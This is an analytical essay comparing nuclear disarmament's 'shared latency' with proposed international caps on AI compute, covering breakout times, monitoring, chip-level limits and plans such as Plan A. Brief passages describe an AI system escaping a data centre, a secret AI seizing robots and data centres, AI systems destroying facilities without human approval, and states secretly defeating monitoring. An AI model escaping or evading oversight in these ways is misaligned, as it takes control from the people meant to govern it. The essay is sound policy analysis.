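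Schelling doubted that inspectors could prevent countries from preparing to rearm. He wrote that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator, and that only a whistleblower would be likely to reveal it. A responsible government would make sure it could get such material in a crisis, and would have to assume that other responsible governments had done the same. As soon as war looked likely, each would start to rearm for fear that the others already had.

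A small suspicion would be enough to start this race. If a government thinks that being caught unarmed would be ten times as bad as starting an unnecessary race, it should rearm when it sees more than a 1 in 11 chance that its rival has already begun. Governments can rarely rule out a chance that small during a crisis, and the rival is making the same calculation.

The winner of the race would have strong reasons to use its lead before losing it. Schelling thought it might attack its enemies' nuclear facilities with its first few weapons while it built more. It might instead threaten to attack unless they let its inspectors or saboteurs dismantle their programmes. Or it might kill their leaders and demand surrender. Each government could call this self-defence. Countries would therefore keep plans for rapid rearmament and lists of one another's facilities to strike, and "every crisis would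 be a nuclear crisis".

Herman Kahn, another American strategist, had given a similar warning in 1960. He thought a country that gained a lead after disarmament broke down might feel it was performing a public service by stopping its opponent before the balance of terror returned. He also thought large arsenals made cheating less important. If two countries have 1,000 warheads each, 20 hidden ones change little, but if both are supposed to have none, 20 could decide a war. Kahn thought the ability to rearm quickly would reduce what a country could gain by breaking an arms control agreement, but he doubted that it could support complete disarmament.

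The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in *The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament* (1998) that disarmament could make rearmament races more dangerous. During the Cold War, a superpower that fell behind by a few hundred warheads could still destroy its opponent. A country that falls behind in a race from zero may have nothing to retaliate with. Such a race is also most likely when relations between governments are at their worst.

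Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons generally kept the peace, rejected Schell's slogan. In *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1997), he argued that factories cannot stop other factories from producing goods and that only what factories produce can deter. He also expected the arms race to continue as a competition in speed, with countries constantly worrying that rivals were finding ways to rearm faster.

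### Protected factories and monitored timetables

Supporters answer Schelling mainly by trying to make the first few weapons useless. Ford writes that the physicist Sidney Drell and the geophysicist Raymond Jeanloz argued in 2010 that countries could spread their rearmament facilities among deep tunnels that would probably survive an attack. A government that knew its facilities were safe could wait out a crisis, because it could still rearm and retaliate even if its rival armed first.

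This is the most important reply, but it is hard to carry out because a country has to protect an entire chain of work. In Ford's example of a submarine missile, crews would have to reassemble the warhead, make the missile ready, join the two, load them onto the submarine, keep the port working and get the submarine safely out to sea. If each of these six steps independently had a 90% chance of surviving an attack, the whole chain would have only a 53% chance. Giving every step a backup site with the same odds would raise the figure to 94%, but the country would have to build and guard twice as many sites. A missile already at sea needs none of this, because an enemy can stop it only by finding the submarine or shooting the missile down.

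Inspections add to the problem, because a list of rearmament facilities is also a list of targets. Mazarr conceded that verification trades off fairly directly against the facilities' survival, and that there might be no way around this. Deep tunnels would help, since an enemy that knows where a tunnel is may still be unable to destroy it, but ports and roads cannot be put underground.

A treaty could also try to equalize rebuilding times by setting and monitoring a standard state of readiness, as Schell suggested. Countries would start from very different positions. Russia regularly remanufactures its warheads, while the United States maintains old ones, so Russia can probably make many more plutonium cores. Rebuilding times also depend on missiles, trained crews, safety rules and secret weapon designs. Ford finds it very hard to imagine governments agreeing to equalize all of these. Even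 if they did, they would have to practise rearming to keep their skills, and a rival might mistake a drill for actual rearmament.

Without practice, accidents would become more likely. In 2007, a US Air Force bomber flew across the country with nuclear-armed cruise missiles that nobody knew were on board. Air Force investigators blamed a decline in focus on nuclear work since 1991. If errors like this can occur in a force that still has nuclear weapons, a hurried rearmament by people who have never handled one would be riskier.

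Two other replies are weaker. Mazarr thought countries in a race would be very unlikely to adopt plans to launch weapons as soon as they had assembled them. But plans might not restrain a government that was losing a war and had a monopoly that would last only a few weeks. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command systems, argued that a race would calm down once countries had some weapons ready. Ford objects that if ready weapons make a crisis stable, that is a reason to keep them.

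Missile defences might give other countries more time to respond to a cheat. Schell wanted countries to have large, well-tested defences, which a cheat would have to overcome with a small and untested force. The New Republic's *Nuclear Idealism, Nuclear Realism* remarked that this part of his book could have come from the Pentagon. But a cheat with good defences of its own could stop the few missiles its rivals managed to rebuild. Harald Müller, a German disarmament scholar, would therefore keep each country's defences weak enough for the combined missiles of all the others to overcome easily, though this works only if the others are willing to act together.

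Schelling mentioned a less violent outcome, though he did not sound hopeful about it. Countries in a race could agree to rearm together, each building a small deterrent supervised by the inspectors who had been checking their disarmament. This seems more plausible if the facilities are well protected, because governments would then have time to negotiate.

Shared latency should also be judged against the nuclear system that exists now. Schelling compared it with the "nuclear quiet" of 2009, when he saw no sign of an arms race among the established nuclear powers. *Rethinking a Political Approach to Nuclear Abolition* (Perkovich, Yoshida and Nishida, 2025) reports that by March 2025 China was expanding its arsenal at an unprecedented rate, and the United States and Russia had broken, left or suspended all but one of their arms control agreements. Schelling's account of how a race to rearm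 would begin is still convincing, but his claim that the existing system is safer is weaker than it was in 2009.

### Threats that latency does not deter

Shared latency is meant to deter a country that wants a nuclear monopoly, but many countries want nuclear weapons for other reasons, such as fear of a neighbour with a stronger army. Perkovich and colleagues ask how anyone would reassure Pakistan about India after disarmament, or Estonia about Russia. Pakistan might prefer that both it and India rearm rather than face India's larger conventional forces without nuclear weapons, in which case the prospect of Indian rearmament would do little to stop it.

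Shared latency may also fail to deter a quick conventional attack. Waltz described an aggressor that seizes a city before its opponent can rebuild nuclear weapons. Once rearmed, the opponent would have to threaten nuclear war to get the city back, and the aggressor might not believe the threat.

The system also becomes more complicated as more countries join. Nine countries form 36 pairs of possible rivals, and 40 countries form 780. By 1997, experts thought perhaps 40 countries had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons. A single country's decision to rearm could set off many others, which the American analyst Brad Roberts called "wildfire" proliferation. A president who foresaw this might hesitate to answer even a clear breach. If rivals noticed that reluctance, it would weaken the threat on which the system depends.

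### Evidence from countries with latent capability

Political scientists have studied whether latency protects a country, usually by looking at countries that can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from used reactor fuel. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Influence without Arms* (2024) combines statistics with case studies of such countries, including Japan, Germany and Brazil. Fuhrmann describes three ways latency might deter an attack. The country could threaten to build nuclear weapons in response, build them during the war and strike later, or leave its enemy unsure whether it already has nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann finds that latency can strengthen deterrence and bring influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

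Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark were more sceptical in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017). They found that latency brought countries few of the political and security benefits usually associated with nuclear weapons, and that it also had drawbacks. The two works disagree about how much latency helps, but neither treats it as a reliable substitute for a bomb.

Both studies also describe a world in which several countries have nuclear weapons. Some latent countries are safe because a nuclear ally protects them, and they have influence partly because that ally wants to keep them from building nuclear weapons. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice hurried to Tokyo to reaffirm the alliance, and Japan's foreign minister said his country was not considering nuclear weapons. In a disarmed world, the United States would have no nuclear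 weapons to reassure Japan with. Iran had no nuclear ally to protect it, and its very short breakout time did not prevent two nuclear powers from attacking it in 2025.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A country with dangerous neighbours has more reason to build an enrichment plant and is more likely to end up in a war, so latency may look more provocative than it is. The statistics also compare individual countries, whereas the argument for shared latency concerns a world in which every major rival can rearm and none has a weapon. That situation has not existed since the first bombs were built, so the data contain no examples of it.

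The closest example of two latent rivals is probably India and Pakistan in the 1990s. In 1993, CIA director James Woolsey said that both could assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, and that it made little difference whether they had done so. They did not fight a nuclear war, but the arrangement ended in 1998, when both tested weapons. Argentina and Brazil, which had both developed enrichment technology, agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear sites. They were on much better terms than India and Pakistan, and neither had built a bomb.

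## Whether shared latency can steady an AI cap

Schell's idea that factories can deter factories has a counterpart in AI. Suppose every member of a cap has a similar number of chips, a similar research staff and models trained to just below the limit. If one member starts a forbidden training run, the others start their own as soon as they find out. The defector then leads by only the time the others took to notice and decide, and the cap no longer restrains them.

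LawAI, a think tank that works on law and AI, gives a reason to want rivals to stay even in a race for decisive military technology. A country that falls behind has a strong incentive to attack the leader before the race ends, because it may not get another chance. If the United States and China obtained the technology at the same time, the existing balance of power would survive.

The nuclear argument depended on similar rebuilding times, factories that could survive an attack, prompt detection, and a head start too short to be decisive. Similar restart times are probably easier to arrange for AI than for nuclear weapons. The value of a head start is the hardest problem, because AI research might speed up so much that a lead of a few weeks would be decisive.

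### Equal chips and exposed data centres

A country under a nuclear ban would have to rebuild its weapons, but a country under an AI cap may already own data centres full of working chips. It could switch them from serving customers to training within days. The training time would then depend on how many chips it has.

Plan A's team expects the United States to hold about 35% of the world's compute in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%, according to Forethought. If a forbidden run took the United States 30 days, the same run would take China about 53. If China started five days later, it would finish about four weeks behind. Before the deal, the American and Chinese shares are 80% and 8%, so China would need 300 days and, with the same five-day delay, would finish about nine months behind. Shared latency therefore requires members to even out their chips first, which the country with the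 most chips has little reason to accept.

The data centres also have to survive an attack. Schell wanted a capacity to rearm that could withstand a first strike, but a large data centre is hard to hide or bury, and members of a cap would have told one another where theirs are. Forethought describes how a defector might exploit this by undermining the monitoring, starting its project in secret and preparing to destroy its rivals' data centres as soon as the rivals noticed. Rivals could keep copies of their models in a bunker, but they could not restart without chips, so the defector's head start would grow from days to however long they needed to rebuild.

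Plan A makes data centres vulnerable on purpose. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's after a breach. This may deter a country from cheating if it fears losing its compute. It also makes a restart less reliable, because a country that cheats and strikes first can destroy the chips its rival would need to restart.

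Plan A partly addresses this by keeping some chips in storage, safe from such strikes. But each country's share of the stored chips matches its share of chips before the deal. If the two countries destroyed each other's data centres, the United States would go from having about twice China's compute to having ten times as much, at the point when equality was supposed to deter them.

### What a head start is worth

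In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) give the most careful argument that equally matched rivals can restrain themselves. They model two profit-seeking firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to develop its AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at a steady pace that is slower than full speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

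In the restrained equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader eventually stops and waits for either its rival or safety research. Once the firms are level with each other and with safety research, they advance together at its pace. Both do better this way than by racing if

yearly disaster risk from racing ≥ (1 − g) × yearly profit growth from racing

where g is the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed, and the risk is an average that takes account of how the danger grows. If racing raises both firms' profits by 10% a year and safety research moves at half speed, restraint raises profits by 5% a year. It is therefore better for both if racing carries a risk of at least 5% a year.

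Restraint can collapse even when it is better for both firms. Fudenberg and Koh find that two evenly matched firms race when risk is low. When risk is intermediate, they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When risk is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its newest capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, which makes restraint harder to sustain. A delay in detecting violations would likewise make a cap harder to sustain.

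This result is encouraging partly because a firm in the model never wins outright. If it gets ahead, it earns more until its rival catches up. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the opposite, that the first country to build artificial general intelligence it can control will dominate the other completely. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is at least

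(cost of acting + chance of failure × damage from war) ÷ chance of success

If a country loses 1 unit by striking, a war would do 100 units of damage and the strike has a 50% chance of success, the prize must be worth 102 units to justify the strike. If the chance of success is only 10%, the prize must be worth 910. A secure arsenal therefore strongly discourages attack, and more so as war becomes more destructive. In the AI race, the size of a possible disaster does not affect the decision, because a country that waits does not make the world safer if its rival goes ahead anyway.

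That conclusion is too strong for a working cap, because one country's restraint does prevent some danger if its rival is also waiting. The assumption of complete dominance is also doubtful. A lead of months is unlikely to let a country disarm a major nuclear power, though governments may act on the belief that it would.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that near-equality can be dangerous. In its model, each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states are almost level, racing is most likely to change who wins, so both race unless they think a catastrophe would be very bad. When the gap is wide, the leader may feel safe enough to pause, although the other state may then try to overtake it. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither state is sure that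 superintelligence is possible.

Each state in this model chooses only once, so neither can respond to the other's sprint by restarting. Shared latency can steady a cap only if states can respond this way. Fudenberg and Koh let firms react to each other, which is why they are more optimistic about evenly matched rivals. The disagreement is largely about whether a rival would still have time to react.

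### Monitoring or limits built into chips

How fast the others can restart also depends on the kind of cap. Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". These are secure processors that would sit alongside AI chips and either prove to other countries what the chips had done or block certain uses. Members could use the processors only for monitoring and rely on one another to retaliate after a breach, or they could use them to block forbidden work, under rules that no country could change on its own.

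Aarne and Petrie assume two blocs and give the cap a value of 1. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both have a value of 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting if

value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × first defector's chance of winning < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, the cap holds as long as the first to defect has less than a 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to 56%.

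A country can leave a monitoring agreement very easily, since it can still run whatever it wants on its chips. Its rival can do the same as soon as it detects the breach, so the defector's chance of winning stays fairly close to 50%. Limits built into chips are harder to escape, and if they work, they prevent a breach altogether. But one side might secretly find a way around them. Its rival's chips would still be limited when the breach was discovered, and the rival might need a long time to remove those limits.

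Suppose the first party to defect has a 60% chance of winning under monitoring and an 85% chance after secretly defeating the chips' limits. With the values above, defecting is worth 0.81 in the first case and 1.15 in the second, so only the monitoring agreement holds. A cheater would also know whether its method worked before committing itself, and could wait until the odds were good.

The speed and scale of a breach would depend on the method. If engineers had to tamper with every chip by hand, a breach would be slow and limited, but a software flaw could free a very large number of chips at once. Aarne and Petrie conclude that monitoring is probably more stable, provided it would keep the dangers under control. They also warn that members would have large amounts of unrestricted compute, so if a monitoring agreement broke down, the race that followed could be extremely fast.

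The 74% limit is somewhat generous because Aarne and Petrie treat defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe. They acknowledge that a government would probably rather lose to other people than to AI. If losing to a rival is worth half as much as the cap, the limit falls to 61%, and the monitoring agreement in the example only just holds.

They make an important exception for the case where a country could win by breaking the rules for a very short time, perhaps a few hours. Limits built into chips would then be more stable than monitoring, because under monitoring the other countries could not react quickly enough. In April 2025 they did not consider such a quick win plausible, but it could become plausible under a cap that lets compute keep growing for years.

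### Plan A's enforced tie

Plan A tries to make countries more equal by having the American and Chinese governments raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same time and by the same amount. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes this as an "enforced tie" and thinks it would appeal to China because China is losing the race.

The two countries would also share nearly all their research. According to a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a METR employee who supports the idea, everyone could see almost anything that any AI researcher could see, such as training code or model designs. Outside experts, including people at rival companies, could then point out violations as they happened. Companies would have less reason to race for a dangerous new algorithm, because their competitors would get it immediately.

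Plan A's team also worries about what one company or government might do with a large lead. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power across more companies and countries among the plan's main aims. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo favoured comparable capability in many places over one overwhelming lead. These are good reasons to want equality even if it doesn't deter cheating.

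The United States would bear most of the burden. The METR employee concedes that it would have to give up a huge part of its lead over China. Forethought adds that if the deal broke down and a race began, China would have nearly caught up in compute, would know all the algorithms, and might well win given its industrial strength. Equality gives China less reason to attack but makes the deal riskier for the United States.

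Forethought's larger objection is that more and more companies and countries would have what they need for an intelligence explosion. It cites an estimate by Plan A's team that ten times as much compute makes such an explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year before the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day in 2040 (about 600 times as fast). A defector could also use every published algorithm that members had agreed not to use.

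If rivals need five days to notice and decide, they start about a third of the way through the two-week explosion. In the 2040 case, the defector finishes before they start, so their ability to move just as quickly doesn't help them. Each member also has to worry about all the others, so it may be tempted to go first. Schelling expected similar fears to make countries rearm in a crisis, but he thought rearming would take weeks.

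### Two equal rivals in Gan's model

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has paused. Both countries consider the cap worthwhile until month 18.9, when the response window falls below the critical window of 6.89 months. Gan also finds that the cap usually ends sooner when the two countries are more alike.

The follower takes as long as 12 months to catch up because it depends heavily on copying, which slows down as it gets closer to the leader. If copying provides 41% of its initial progress instead of 81%, it catches up in 7.6 months, and support for the cap ends after 2.5 months. If the follower has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so the cap never starts.

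A larger lead in capability can make up for the lack of a compute advantage. When neither side copies, a cap is worthwhile on the first day only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half as much compute as the leader, and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter as much.

If the countries are equal in both compute and capability, any secret progress puts a cheating country ahead. If getting ahead is enough to be decisive, the response window is zero, and no amount of monitoring can deter a breach.

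Equal rivals can sustain a cap only if a cheat has to get some distance ahead before its lead is decisive. Gan measures this distance as the progress a country would make in the first Δ (delta) months of full-speed development. Growing compute doubles the speed of research every year, so a cheat that starts d months into the pause covers the distance sooner:

response window = 12 × log₂(1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) ÷ 2^(d/12))

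On the first day, d is zero and the window is Δ months. If Δ is 12 and the cheating starts a year later, the window is 12 × log₂(1.5), or 7.0 months. The table gives Gan's results in months.

| Decisive lead (Δ) | Window at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Support for the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never begins |
| 6 | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Never begins |
| 9 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 2.7 | Month 5.7 |
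| 12 | 12.0 | 7.0 | 3.9 | Month 12.4 |
| 18 | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 | Month 22.8 |

A six-month decisive lead never supports an agreement, because the window starts below the 6.89 months an agreement needs. A 12-month lead supports one until month 12.4. The main example also starts with a 12-month window, but its agreement lasts until month 18.9. Growing compute does not speed up the follower's copying in that example, whereas it does speed up the research that an equal rival relies on entirely.

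These dates assume that a country can restart the moment it detects a breach. By the same formula, a two-month response delay would end support for a cap in the 12-month case around month 7, and a five-month delay would end it after about a week. Halving Gan's monitoring cost would help a great deal. The critical window would be 3.4 months, and even a six-month decisive lead would support a cap until about month 11.

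Gan's model already includes the response that is supposed to make shared latency work. A country that detects a breach in time restarts and regains its half of control. Equality still shortens the cap in most cases, because a clear leader has time before the follower catches up and becomes a threat, and equals don't have that time. Equal bargaining power is more helpful. When two countries can differ only in how much control they expect to win in a race, the critical window is shortest if each expects half.

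Equality therefore makes a cap more stable only when a decisive lead takes a long time to build, or when monitoring is cheap and the response is fast. If a lead required years of building weapons or factories, equal rivals would have plenty of time to respond. But if the first country to automate AI research could win within months, the rivals would be safer with fewer chips each than with equally large stocks.

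### More than two parties

All of these models have only two players. Roussel and colleagues justify this by noting that few countries have the necessary compute and talent, but they expect that adding players would leave less room for a moratorium.

Gan's payoffs suggest why a cap is harder to sustain among three countries than between two. If three equal countries share control and all the costs and risks stay the same, each expects a third of control under the cap or in a race, but a country that cheats successfully still takes everything. The value of the cap to each country falls from 2.5 to 1.9 and the value of a race falls from 1.0 to 0.6, while a successful breach is still worth 3.2. The critical window therefore rises from 6.9 to 14.4 months. A 12-month decisive lead would then never support a cap, and an 18-month lead would support one only until about month 6. If the three countries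 split the costs that two would have paid, the critical window would be 9.6 months, although monitoring three countries would probably cost more.

The threat to restart also becomes less believable as the number of countries grows. Waiting while a cheat wins is worth 0.6 to each country. With three countries, restarting is also worth 0.6, so each would be indifferent between the two. With four, restarting is worth only 0.4, so each would rather wait. This is a rough extension of a model with invented payoffs, but the problem is realistic. A country that expects only a small share of control has less reason to join a dangerous race and may hope that another country will.

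More members also mean more possible cheats. If each member has a 5% chance of attempting a breakout in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one tries is about 10% with two members and 40% with ten.

Plan A would have to deal with this eventually. Alexander describes the other countries as observers without a real vote, and says they could not do much with AI anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the forecast that these countries will hold 45% of the world's compute by 2040. Forethought considers a case in which Europe catches up, with some of its data centres within reach of the United States and others within reach of China. The United States could then no longer stop a European breakout by itself. It would have to trust China to help, but China might break out with Europe instead. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a similar problem with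 voting, since neither superpower would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

Limits built into chips would have a similar problem. Aarne and Petrie describe a system in which the chips' rules expire unless members renew them. If renewal required a majority of three blocs, any two could refuse and make demands of the third.

One advantage of a larger group is that the members who comply may together have far more compute than the cheat. Suppose four members have equal numbers of chips, and one starts a forbidden run that will take it 90 days. If the other three notice after 30 days and pool their chips, they can finish the same run in another 30 days, a month before the cheat. But they would have to trust one another with the system they had all agreed not to build, and decide who would control it.

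## Ways to lengthen breakout time

There is a limit to how quickly inspectors and governments can act, so the designers of a cap may also try to slow the breakout. Training time is the compute a breakout needs divided by the compute the defector's chips supply each day. A cap can keep the compute needed high, reduce the daily supply, or let rivals take the chips away once a breach begins.

### Lowering the cap

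Lowering the cap adds little to training time, even though a defector has to start with a weaker model. If a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP, a defector with a million H100-equivalents needs about 8.5 months to train it from a cap of 10^27 FLOP and about 9.5 months from 10^24.

The larger benefit of a low cap is that it denies members AI systems that can do AI research. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains such a system, because once one exists, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A low cap also rules out every safe and useful system above it, and governments would probably face growing pressure to raise the cap.

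### Reducing the stock of chips

A tenfold cut in a member's chips makes a training run take ten times as long, but it leaves less computing power for ordinary users, and better algorithms would erode the added time. Better algorithms would cancel the cut in a little over two years if the compute needed for the run halves every 8 months, or in more than six years if it halves every 24 months.

A limit on how companies use their chips would be easier to accept. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo suggested that the United States require leading AI companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guessed that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. But it would do little to slow an open breakout, because a company that broke the rule could increase its research compute fivefold without buying more chips.

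### Restricting research

Restricting research slows the decline in how much compute a breakout needs. Scher and colleagues assume this amount falls threefold a year, so inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large each year. At that rate, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips outside monitored sites would have to fall below one chip within three years. Progress can also come in jumps. The Transformer reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A completely different approach to AI might need much less compute from the start.

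The MIRI draft would therefore ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, while allowing specialised work such as self-driving cars. The draft estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and encourage whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. However, a government could hide a small research team much more easily than a large data centre.

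Plan A takes nearly the opposite approach. Companies publish their research, which weakens the incentive to race for new algorithms, and regulators decide which methods are too dangerous to use. According to a participant in the discussion of *AI 2040*, one of the scenario's authors conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

Another participant doubted that regulators could manage this. They gave the example of an Indian company that publishes a way to make its AI smoother to use, after which academics gradually notice that the AI also seems smarter. By the time American regulators have raised the matter with India, European and American companies have copied the method. This participant thought such rules could slow progress by no more than a factor of two. Even halving the pace would help a great deal. In the earlier worked example, three years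 of progress cut a training run from 7.9 years to 128 days. At half the pace, the run would still take about 20 months.

A third participant wanted only researchers with security clearances to learn about advanced methods, with Chinese officials present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Both governments could still use any extremely efficient method in secret, and outsiders would find it harder to judge whether new systems were safe.

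### Protecting models from theft

A country that steals a finished model saves the time it would take to train one. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander describes data centres with network connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards who search people for storage devices. These measures are meant to stop an AI system from escaping, but they would also hinder thieves.

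A site would have to limit outgoing data to about 13 kilobits a second for one terabyte to take 20 years to copy. A data centre that serves many customers has to send much more than that, so its operators would also need to check what data leaves. The operators could do little against the government that controls the site unless guards from a rival country were there.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated the American AI companies, and thinks much of China's progress comes from copying them. If so, better security or slower American research would slow China. Under Plan A, companies would publish their methods anyway, so security would protect only the weights.

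### Making new compute reversible

Plan A lets the stock of chips grow, but rivals could destroy the new chips if the deal collapsed. Everyone would then be left with roughly the hardware they had before the deal.

Kokotajlo would use two methods together. The chips would stop working without a regular code from the rival country. Since someone might find a way around the codes, the plan also puts the new data centres in countries such as Mongolia and Canada, where the rival could reach them. In a crisis, each country could seize the other's sites, though the staff would probably destroy the chips first to stop the rival from getting them. Kokotajlo thinks these seizures would be less likely to start a world war than missile strikes on data centres outside Washington.

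Host countries would themselves gain the power to destroy the data centres. Kokotajlo expects some to accept the data centres in return for money, influence or part ownership. Friedman objects that host governments and chip-making countries have their own interests and would bargain over sovereignty, technology and security guarantees.

Forethought warns that a defector could also prevent the destruction by secretly disabling the switches and flying in troops to defend its data centres. Members could reduce this risk by keeping their own armed forces away from the countries that host their chips.

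But Forethought worries most that nobody would carry out the threat. The fear of retaliation that prevents nuclear attacks could here stop a country from responding to a breach, because it would lose its own data centres if it destroyed the cheat's. It would also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise rebuild the data centres quickly. By the later years of Plan A, these would make up most of the physical economy.

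Kokotajlo replies that destruction should be expensive, because governments might otherwise threaten it over tariffs. He concedes that governments might do nothing if a rival started building superintelligence and the experts thought it would probably be safe. Withholding a code would be a milder response than seizing a data centre, because whoever withheld it could resume sending it. The threat to withhold it would therefore be easier to believe, but also easier to misuse.

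Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval. This would remove political hesitation but make false alarms very dangerous. If the system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm each day, the chance of at least one over ten years would be about 31%.

### Three designs

According to the blogger hardlyworking1 in *Executive summary*, Plan A begins with countries declaring their compute and the whole world stopping new training runs while governments negotiate. Inspectors would probably check that chips only run existing models. Once the United States and China have their chips in data centres that both can audit, they let companies resume training under the publication rules.

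The shared ceiling on capability rises from the early 2030s. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to the AI systems, data centres on their territory and a share of the wealth. In 2035, the ceiling stops rising near the level of top human experts. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, while other AI systems and people watch them. In the scenario, they solve it well enough for development to restart in 2040. The authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5% to 20%. Even if it does, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe.

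MIRI's agreement is meant to hold AI capability roughly where it is, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI systems. An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would govern it. Scher and colleagues think an American pause alone might gain six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by both countries perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They therefore propose pressing every other country to join, starting with export controls and sanctions and going as far as disrupting a project if necessary.

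Plan S, which the AI Futures Project describes as an alternative to its own proposal, would shut down AI development and ban research on better algorithms. Kokotajlo's main objection is that the deal would probably break down eventually, and progress would resume at full speed. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant proposed a stricter variant to address this. Governments would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines used in those factories, and disperse the engineers. The participant estimated that if the deal failed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years.

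| | Plan A | MIRI's agreement | Plan S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Rising ceiling, with a pause from 2035 to 2040 | No large runs | No AI development |
| Research | Published, with some methods forbidden | Dangerous research forbidden | Algorithm research forbidden |
| Chips | Stock grows, but rivals can destroy new chips | Allowed under monitoring | Destroyed in the strict variant |
| Intended length | About a decade | Possibly decades | As long as the deal lasts |

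Scher and colleagues also considered dismantling the chip industry. They acknowledge that leaving chips in place may make breakout time too short, and that without them a country might need a decade or more to break out. They kept the chips so that people could keep using existing AI and governments would be more likely to sign. Their proposal relies on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

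### Abundant or scarce chips

The designs differ most on how many chips the world should have. The table compares three hypothetical worlds. In each, a dangerous system takes 10^28 FLOP, algorithms do not improve, and somebody has hidden 100,000 H100-equivalents.

| | Abundant chips | Scarce chips | No chip industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared chips per member | 100 million | 1 million | None |
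| Time for an open breakout | 3 days | 9.5 months | 10 to 20 years |
| Time for the hidden cluster | 7.9 years | 7.9 years | 7.9 years |
| Hidden cluster as a share of one member's declared chips | 0.1% | 10% | No declared chips to compare |

The hidden cluster takes equally long in every case, but rivals' ability to catch up varies greatly. With abundant chips, a rival that discovered the project could complete the same run in three days. With no chip industry, the rival would need a decade or more, and its only quick response would be to destroy the cluster.

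This is the main argument for Plan A. Its defenders also say governments could adjust the pace of legal AI to stay ahead of any hidden project. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, one of them estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal. If all legal development stopped, even a slow hidden project might eventually take the lead.

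Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips as well as their share of the total. A hidden cluster that can build superintelligence could cause a catastrophe even if legal data centres are a thousand times as large.

Algorithmic progress makes a hidden cluster much more dangerous. A member of the Plan A team imagined a secret project that made algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040, while the rest of the world went without advanced chips. That gain would cut the time the cluster in the example needs from 7.9 years to between 29 days and 9.5 months.

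The participant who proposed dismantling the chip industry was less worried. They thought that espionage would probably expose the project and that governments willing to destroy their own factories would also bomb it. The chips might fail after about five years of use, with no replacements available. A secret AI would also have trouble turning its intelligence into power in a world without advanced robots or data centres, whereas under Plan A many would already exist and it could try to take some over.

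Kokotajlo points out that if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge legal data centres could do it in a few months or less. He uses this to argue that the current race is dangerous, but it also strengthens Forethought's case against letting the legal stock grow.

Forethought favors banning new chips and chip factories at first and letting capability rise slowly through better software. If the deal failed, a defector would have to build more hardware before it could use much more compute. Forethought accepts that software leaks to hidden projects more easily than hardware does. Members could partly offset this with better security, algorithms that work well only at large scale, and software that runs badly on anyone else's chips.

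Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but notes that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger versions of familiar ones. Extra chips would let developers use safer designs even if they needed ten times as much compute.

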